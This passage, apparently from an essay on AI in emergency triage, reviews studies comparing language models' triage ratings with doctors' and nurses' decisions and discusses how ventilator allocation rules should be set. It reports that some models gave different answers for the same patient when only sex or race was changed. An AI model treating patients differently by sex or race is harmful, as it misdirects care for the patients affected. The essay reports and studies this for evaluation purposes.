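Agreement ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 in its Instant mode to 0.467 for DeepSeek, well below the usual figure for nurses. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did. They differed widely on admissions, so a hospital using Qwen 3 and one using GPT-5 Instant would get opposite kinds of mistakes. Qwen 3 identified about 79% of the patients whom doctors admitted but would also have admitted 43% of those whom doctors sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients.

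The study can't show how often the models were wrong, because it treated the doctors' own decisions as the correct answers and didn't track what happened to the patients. The doctors could also see the patients, while the models had only the notes. The prompt told the models to use the Emergency Severity Index but didn't include its text or any examples from the hospital.

Local examples seem to matter a lot. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o scored 0.92 on practice cases from the index's official handbook but only 0.56 against nurses' decisions on real patients at an American hospital. Adding 40 similar past cases to each prompt raised the second score to 0.65. The original gap was probably due in part to local custom, which a model can't learn from a handbook. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same file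 can treat similar patients differently. When the researchers changed only the sex and race in real patients' records, some models changed their answers between the male and female versions of the same patient, and did so more for some racial groups than for others.

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, gave a DeepSeek model Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar past cases. Its accuracy on 236 patients rose from 54% to 80%. Its agreement (kappa) with the consensus of senior nurses was 0.902, compared with 0.887 between nurses. As with examiners, this comparison flatters the system because a consensus is steadier than one nurse. Wong and Wong also checked the outcomes of 226 of the patients. Of the 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the system had flagged 124 and the nurses on duty 117, with a similar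 rate of false alarms. The difference is only seven patients at one hospital, but it is much better evidence than the kappa because it doesn't depend on the nurses' judgment.

Suppose a woman of 62 arrives with an aching jaw and nausea. Her vital signs are normal, and the nurse is thinking of assigning triage level 3. The assistant's best option is to recommend level 2, because these can be signs of a heart attack, rather than to present both levels as defensible or only summarise her symptoms. The nurse has a minute or two, the question has an answer, and leaving a heart attack patient in the waiting room is far worse than doing an unnecessary heart tracing. If nobody had taken her blood pressure, the assistant should ask for it first.

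Even here, a hospital has to make a value judgment about how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one heart attack, since every false alarm makes somebody else wait. The hospital should set that threshold openly for all its nurses, because patients would gain nothing if it varied with the nurse on duty.

### Who gets the last ventilator

In a disaster, triage can also mean deciding who gets scarce treatment, and accurate predictions don't settle who should have it. Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator and only one is left. Anna is 71, and with the ventilator she has a 70% chance of surviving and could then expect to live ten more years. Ben is 38, with a 55% chance and 40 more years. A hospital that wants to save the most lives would choose Anna. One that wants to save the most years of life would choose Ben, since treating him saves an expected 22 years (0.55 ×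 40) and treating Anna saves seven (0.70 × 10). Other hospitals would treat whoever arrived first or draw lots.

Hospitals disagree about these principles. Antommaria and colleagues (2020) reviewed 26 ventilator policies from American hospitals during the pandemic. Nearly all used expected benefit to the patient as a criterion, but only half used age and about a third used a lottery.

Many crisis plans have a triage officer or committee make the decision instead of the doctor at the bedside. New York State's 2015 ventilator guidelines do this, and doctors themselves argued for it in 2020. Truog, Mitchell and Daley wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a committee lets the treating doctors remain advocates for their own patients and spares them some of the emotional burden. White and Lo's model policy separates treatment from triage partly to make decisions more objective. Ben's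 and Anna's doctors each have a duty to fight for their own patient. If they decided between themselves, the more persuasive or more senior doctor might win. A committee can compare all the patients in the hospital under one rule.

This is an argument for consistency from a profession that usually defends its members' judgment, but it has limits. The consistency comes from a rule that identifiable people adopted in advance and can defend in public. Such a rule can still be unjust. An old Alabama plan listed people with profound intellectual disability as unlikely candidates for ventilators, and the state withdrew it in 2020 after a civil rights complaint. Ashana and colleagues (2021) found that a severity score used in many plans overestimated Black patients' risk of dying, so hospitals that used it to rank patients could have wrongly given some of them lower priority. People could find such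 faults and object because these policies were written down.

An assistant that told Ben's doctor to give him the ventilator would have decided for the whole hospital that saving more years of life matters more than saving more lives. Listing defensible principles would be no better at the bedside, because it would give the doctor a choice that the crisis rules had deliberately taken away. The assistant should not recommend who receives the ventilator. It can estimate Ben's chance of survival, give the margin of error and send the case to the triage officer.

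The committee that writes the policy needs to see the range of principles, ideally months before the emergency, with the strongest argument for each and an estimate of which patients would lose under it. Once the committee has chosen a rule, the triage officer can use a single answer. If the rule is to save the most lives, the assistant should name Anna, provided the evidence is good enough to distinguish a 70% chance from a 55% one. If it isn't, the assistant should report a tie, and the officer should use the policy's tie-breaker, which in New York's guidelines is a lottery.
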